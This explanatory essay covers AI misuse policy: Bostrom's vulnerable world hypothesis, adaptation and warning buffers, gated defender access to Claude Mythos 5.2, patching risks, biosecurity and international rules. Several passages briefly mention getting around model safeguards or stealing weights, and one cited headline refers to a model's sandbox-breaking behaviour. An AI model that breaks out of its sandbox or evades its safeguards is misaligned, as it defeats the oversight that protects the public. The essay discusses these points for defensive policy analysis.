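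The hypothesis is that some level of technology would make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably solve global cooperation problems, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

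The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

Changing people's minds would do little to reduce this danger. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. He estimates that halving their number would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether a disaster would take one such person or thousands, and halving the total would prevent it only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one.

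He concludes that a general defence against black balls would need extremely effective policing within countries and strong governance between them. As an example of such policing, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI screens the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. The system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. It would take years to build, but there might be only days of warning about a new discovery, so it would have to be built in advance and perhaps kept on standby.

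### Objections to the surveillance

Bostrom himself lists many of the objections. Such a system could protect a dictator from rebellion or help an intolerant majority stamp out unpopular ways of life. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better one. He does not say whether the protection would be worth these dangers.

The system would also flag many innocent people. Suppose there are 8,000 real plotters among 8 billion people, and the AI flags one innocent person in 1,000 each year. That is 8 million false alarms, or a thousand for every plotter. Bostrom supposes that after losing several cities the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. If the police held everyone this system flagged, they would hold ten times that many. Officers could clear most of them after a second look, but they would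 have to do so without clearing any plotters, since one could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if there is a black ball that lets one malicious person kill billions, argues a commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum. This is a fair defence against critics, who sometimes treat the Panopticon as Bostrom's recommendation. It also means that his hypothesis gives no reason to watch everyone because of AI unless AI is likely to produce a capability that is catastrophic, easy to use and very hard to defend against.

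In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that controls on AI models would be much milder than controls on citizens but could escalate. Nuclear controls work as well as they do because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and they still required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. To keep a dangerous AI capability from spreading, a government would eventually have to restrict open-weight models and access to capable models through paid services. Kapoor and Narayanan ask people who favour such controls to say where they would stop.

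In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner explains the problem by imagining that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors would need to watch only large stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

These objections are strong against preventing diffusion forever, but weaker against delaying it or controlling a few especially dangerous things. Bostrom himself suggests more limited measures, such as background checks at some biology laboratories. He also proposes "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so the protection arrives first. Heim and Pilz expect most capabilities to spread, but want governments to be ready to restrict compute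 if a capability appears that is inherently hard to defend against.

### Adapting to what has spread

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. They divide the path to harm into five steps: somebody develops a capability, others get it, somebody uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Rules about models affect the first two steps, and adaptation affects the last three.

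Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's employees into giving up passwords. The company can hide its employees' contact details to make the attempt harder (avoidance), train employees and limit who may open sensitive files (defence), and mix false documents in with the real ones so that stolen files are worth less (remedy).

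These measures multiply, because

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage from each success

If a hundred attempts each have a 10 percent chance of causing $1 million in damage, the expected loss is $10 million. If adaptation halves the number of attempts, their chance of success, and the damage each causes, the expected loss falls to $1.25 million, even though every criminal still has the model. Adaptation also doesn't restrict legitimate users, whereas a model that refuses to discuss virology may hinder a terrorist but also hinders students and people working on cures.

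The formula is less reassuring when a single successful attack could kill millions. Averages are useful to a bank that suffers many small frauds, because it can absorb the losses and learn from them, but a society might not have the chance to learn from its first engineered pandemic.

The history of computer security is the most encouraging precedent. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the internet made new kinds of attack possible, including self-spreading worms that caused billions of dollars in damage. Companies responded by improving their browsers and operating systems, paying people to report flaws, and testing software automatically, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. Anyone could download the testing tools, which found flaws on a scale no human could match, but defenders gained more from them because they had better access to their own systems. The transition was still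 rough, and for a time 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan say that resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, is the most neglected defence against AI risks and must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that still work when the models can't be controlled.

Resilience is neglected partly for political reasons. Restrictions on AI fall on a few companies, and a president can sometimes impose them alone. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, utilities and hospitals, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit the American government is not good at. Private companies can't be relied on to provide it instead, because most of the damage from misuse would fall on other people. The Institute for Progress warns in *Preparing for Launch*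 that in the worst case the risk to the public could far exceed companies' incentives to prevent it. Even when societies know what to do, they may be slow to do it. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

Governments would also need to know where they are weakest. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes assessing a country's vulnerability and resilience to AI risks, partly with indicators, much as planners do for other hazards. A country with old hospital software and good disease monitoring would then know to spend its money on the software.

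### The leaders' lead as warning time

Adaptation takes time, and the gap between leading developers and everyone else can provide it. Toner calls this gap an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can see what a frontier model will soon let criminals do, and ends when the criminals can get a model that does it. Heim and Pilz describe much the same thing as a "critical period". For a given danger, the idea works if

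time needed to prepare < time between clear warning and wide spread

Governments can lengthen the buffer by forecasting capabilities earlier or by delaying wide release. Toner supports modest delays but objects to policies that try to prevent the spread indefinitely without preparing for it.

If the leading developer keeps quiet about what its models can do, its lead gives others no warning. Developers or outside experts have to test models for dangerous capabilities, preferably before release, and report the results to people who can act on them. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend releasing models in stages, to gradually more people, and giving defenders access to stronger models than attackers have. They cite a case in which this kind of foresight worked, when two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, paid for work on protecting infrastructure because they expected AI that finds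 software flaws to become widespread.

The buffers are short. Most estimates put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the frontier. In 2025 Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its Deep Research system was "on the cusp" of giving such help. If open models are less than a year behind in biology too, that buffer ended by about early 2026. She concedes that adaptation may fail if several threats arrive within a few years, and AI has progressed quickly since she wrote.

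### Claude Mythos 5.2 and access for defenders

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is a good example of giving defenders access to a capability that others can't freely use. Anthropic released it on November 9, 2026, together with Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is generally available, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. According to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so access to Mythos depends on approval rather than price.

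Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the same skill lets a security team find and fix a flaw and lets a criminal exploit it. Anthropic's generally available models therefore block most cybersecurity work, and vetted professionals can apply for one of three levels of access with fewer restrictions. Project Glasswing had earlier given Mythos models to organisations that protect the most critical software. On November 30, Anthropic extended access to verified security teams in the American public sector, as it announced in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*.

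Because Fable and Mythos came out on the same day, defenders' advantage over Anthropic's other customers depends entirely on Fable's safeguards. If somebody finds a reliable way around them, or steals the weights, that advantage disappears. Defenders' advantage over people who use open-weight models is a lead in time, recently about five months. In both cases, a private company decides who counts as a defender.

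Safeguards that block too much also hurt defenders who haven't applied. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers the model's safeguards as strong as its predecessor's. If so, ordinary programmers can now get more help securing their own code.

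The larger difficulty is that many of the organisations most at risk can't use a model like Mythos. A school or small hospital may have nobody who could apply for access, let alone fix the flaws it finds. For this reason, Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing important but insufficient, and want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses.

### Software flaws and the cost of hurried patches

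Software should be the best case for warning time, because a developer can write a fix once and send it to millions of computers. If defenders could use their model to find every flaw that a weaker model can find, and everyone installed the fixes, attackers using the weaker model would have nothing left to exploit. But any search misses some flaws, and new code adds more. Toner thinks defending with a better model can work to some extent in some cases, as one part of a broader effort.

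Once a flaw is found, somebody still has to write and test a fix, and every user has to install it. Some old machines can't be updated. The fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, as happened with Firefox, so defenders have to install it quickly, which carries its own risks.

The technology outages of November 11 to 17, 2026 give some idea of those risks. Failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that organisations were racing to patch flaws found by AI, and that such patching can itself cause glitches. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. However, the government and the companies said there was no evidence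 that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. The NSA's outage is therefore evidence that hurried patching can disable even a very capable organisation, but the week's events do not show that patching caused most of the failures.

Hurried patches could cause more failures as AI finds more flaws. Suppose one such patch in 1,000 breaks something important. An organisation that installs 200 a year would have a failure every five years, on average. If AI finds ten times as many flaws, and the organisation installs ten times as many patches, it would have two failures a year. More testing would prevent some of these but leave the flaws open for longer. Backup systems and well-rehearsed recovery plans seem more worthwhile, because they help with both bad patches and attacks.

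### Biological misuse

Protecting people from a new pathogen takes longer than patching software, because a vaccine must be designed, tested for safety and manufactured before anyone can distribute it to eight billion people. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan note that clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks, even if AI speeds up drug discovery. A few months' warning is much too short for all this. Heim and Pilz warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker, so that even a better model would not make defence easy.

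The table applies the three kinds of adaptation described by Bernardi and colleagues to both dangers. The measures against software attacks are also theirs, and most of those against biological attacks come from Toner and from Kapoor and Narayanan.

| | Attacks on software | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Avoidance** | Detect intruders early; cooperate across borders to prosecute them | Screen orders for synthetic DNA; track dangerous materials |
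| **Defence** | Find and patch flaws; share information about attacks | Monitor for new diseases; stockpile protective equipment |
| **Remedy** | Keep backup power in hospitals; rehearse restarting the power grid | Develop antiviral drugs that work on many viruses; prepare factories to make vaccines quickly |

Most of the biological measures work without anyone knowing which pathogen to expect, so governments can start on them before AI companies report anything alarming. The measures would also help against natural pandemics. Governments can stockpile masks fairly quickly, but developing drugs that work on many viruses takes years of research.

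Defenders have one advantage in biology that they lack in software. A computer attack can go straight from a model to its target, but a would-be bioterrorist, even with perfect instructions, needs materials, equipment and practical skill that people mostly learn by doing. Governments can make these harder to get without controlling any AI model. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Toner also favours DNA screening, as do Kapoor and Narayanan, although these writers disagree about controlling AI.

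Screening has the weakness of any rule that many parties must follow, though. A customer turned away by fifty suppliers can still get the DNA from one that doesn't check. Better AI may also coach novices through some of the practical skills they lack. The case for delaying a model's release is therefore considerably stronger when the danger is biological, as long as someone uses the extra time to prepare.

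### Would many equal systems protect people?

Some people expect widespread AI to be safer because many owners of roughly equal systems could keep one another in check. If one developer is far ahead, everyone depends on its good behaviour. Bernardi and colleagues list more widely shared decision-making power, less concentrated markets and more outside scrutiny among the benefits of open models. These protect against domination by a single company or government.

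Defenders who are as skilled as their attackers are not necessarily as likely to win. If a city's defences stop 99 percent of serious attacks, the city has a 99 percent chance of surviving one attack but only a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred. Its chances improve if defenders learn from one another, so that a fix developed after one attack protects everybody else. That is often possible with software, but harder with a pathogen that spreads for weeks before doctors recognise it.

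The threat of retaliation may restrain governments and companies, which can be found and have something to lose, but it does less to restrain a terrorist group. Even between governments, equal power can be dangerous. Bostrom imagines a "safe first strike", in which either of two nuclear powers could destroy the other's weapons by attacking first. Even if neither wanted a war, each would have reason to fear waiting. The Cold War became more stable in the 1960s, when both sides had enough weapons that could survive an attack, notably on submarines. Similarly, rival AI systems of equal strength would be safer if each side could survive the other's first attack and recover.

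The systems might also be less independent than they look. If ten thousand organisations run copies of the same three open-weight models, a trick that defeats one copy's safeguards will probably work on thousands of others.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* argues that small builders catch up mainly where a capability has a ceiling, so builders would not all be equal at everything. Thousands of groups could have systems about equally good at helping a novice make a known pathogen, while two companies had systems far ahead in research. The smaller groups' systems would then do little to restrain the two leaders, but each would still add to the chance of a biological disaster.

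### Who has to take part in international rules

The number of countries that have to cooperate depends on what the rules are meant to do. Early warning requires cooperation only from the leading developers and perhaps from the governments that can compel them to report. Screening DNA orders requires cooperation from every country that has a supplier. If a single misuse could kill billions, Bostrom argues that every country would need strict preventive controls. One advantage of adaptation is that a country can do much of it alone, but it can't keep out a disease that another country failed to notice.

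Countries without a leading developer have their own reasons to take part. Their people are affected by AI and so deserve a say, as argued earlier. They can also put warnings to practical use, since a hospital in Nairobi may run the same software as one in New York and need the same fix on the same day.

Two initiatives in November 2026 differ greatly in whom they include. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious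 incidents, but the document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

An adaptation buffer needs shared alerts, and two of the most important developers have already joined the Paris Call. But the governments and companies that haven't joined matter a great deal. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, and Google owns about a quarter of it. Chinese companies publish most of the open-weight models nearest the frontier, so a Chinese release will often end a buffer. The agreement doesn't commit any government or company outside it to warn anyone first.

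Guterres's proposal could include all of them, as well as the countries that have no AI industry. So far it is only a request, and states would still have to agree on what the oversight body may inspect and what happens if a government refuses. A year is very fast for a treaty, but at the recent pace of one new model every 51 days, a leading company would release about seven more before the deadline. The UN could get a narrower agreement sooner, perhaps one on alerts alone, and leave inspections for later.

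Much would depend on the American and Chinese governments. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese participants in a long-running dialogue explore whether their countries could coordinate against the misuse of AI by groups such as terrorists. Preventing biological attacks looks like the most promising place to start, since neither government would gain from a terrorist's pandemic. Cooperating on software security would be harder, because both governments' spies use unpatched flaws, and a government that warned its rival about one would lose the chance to exploit it.
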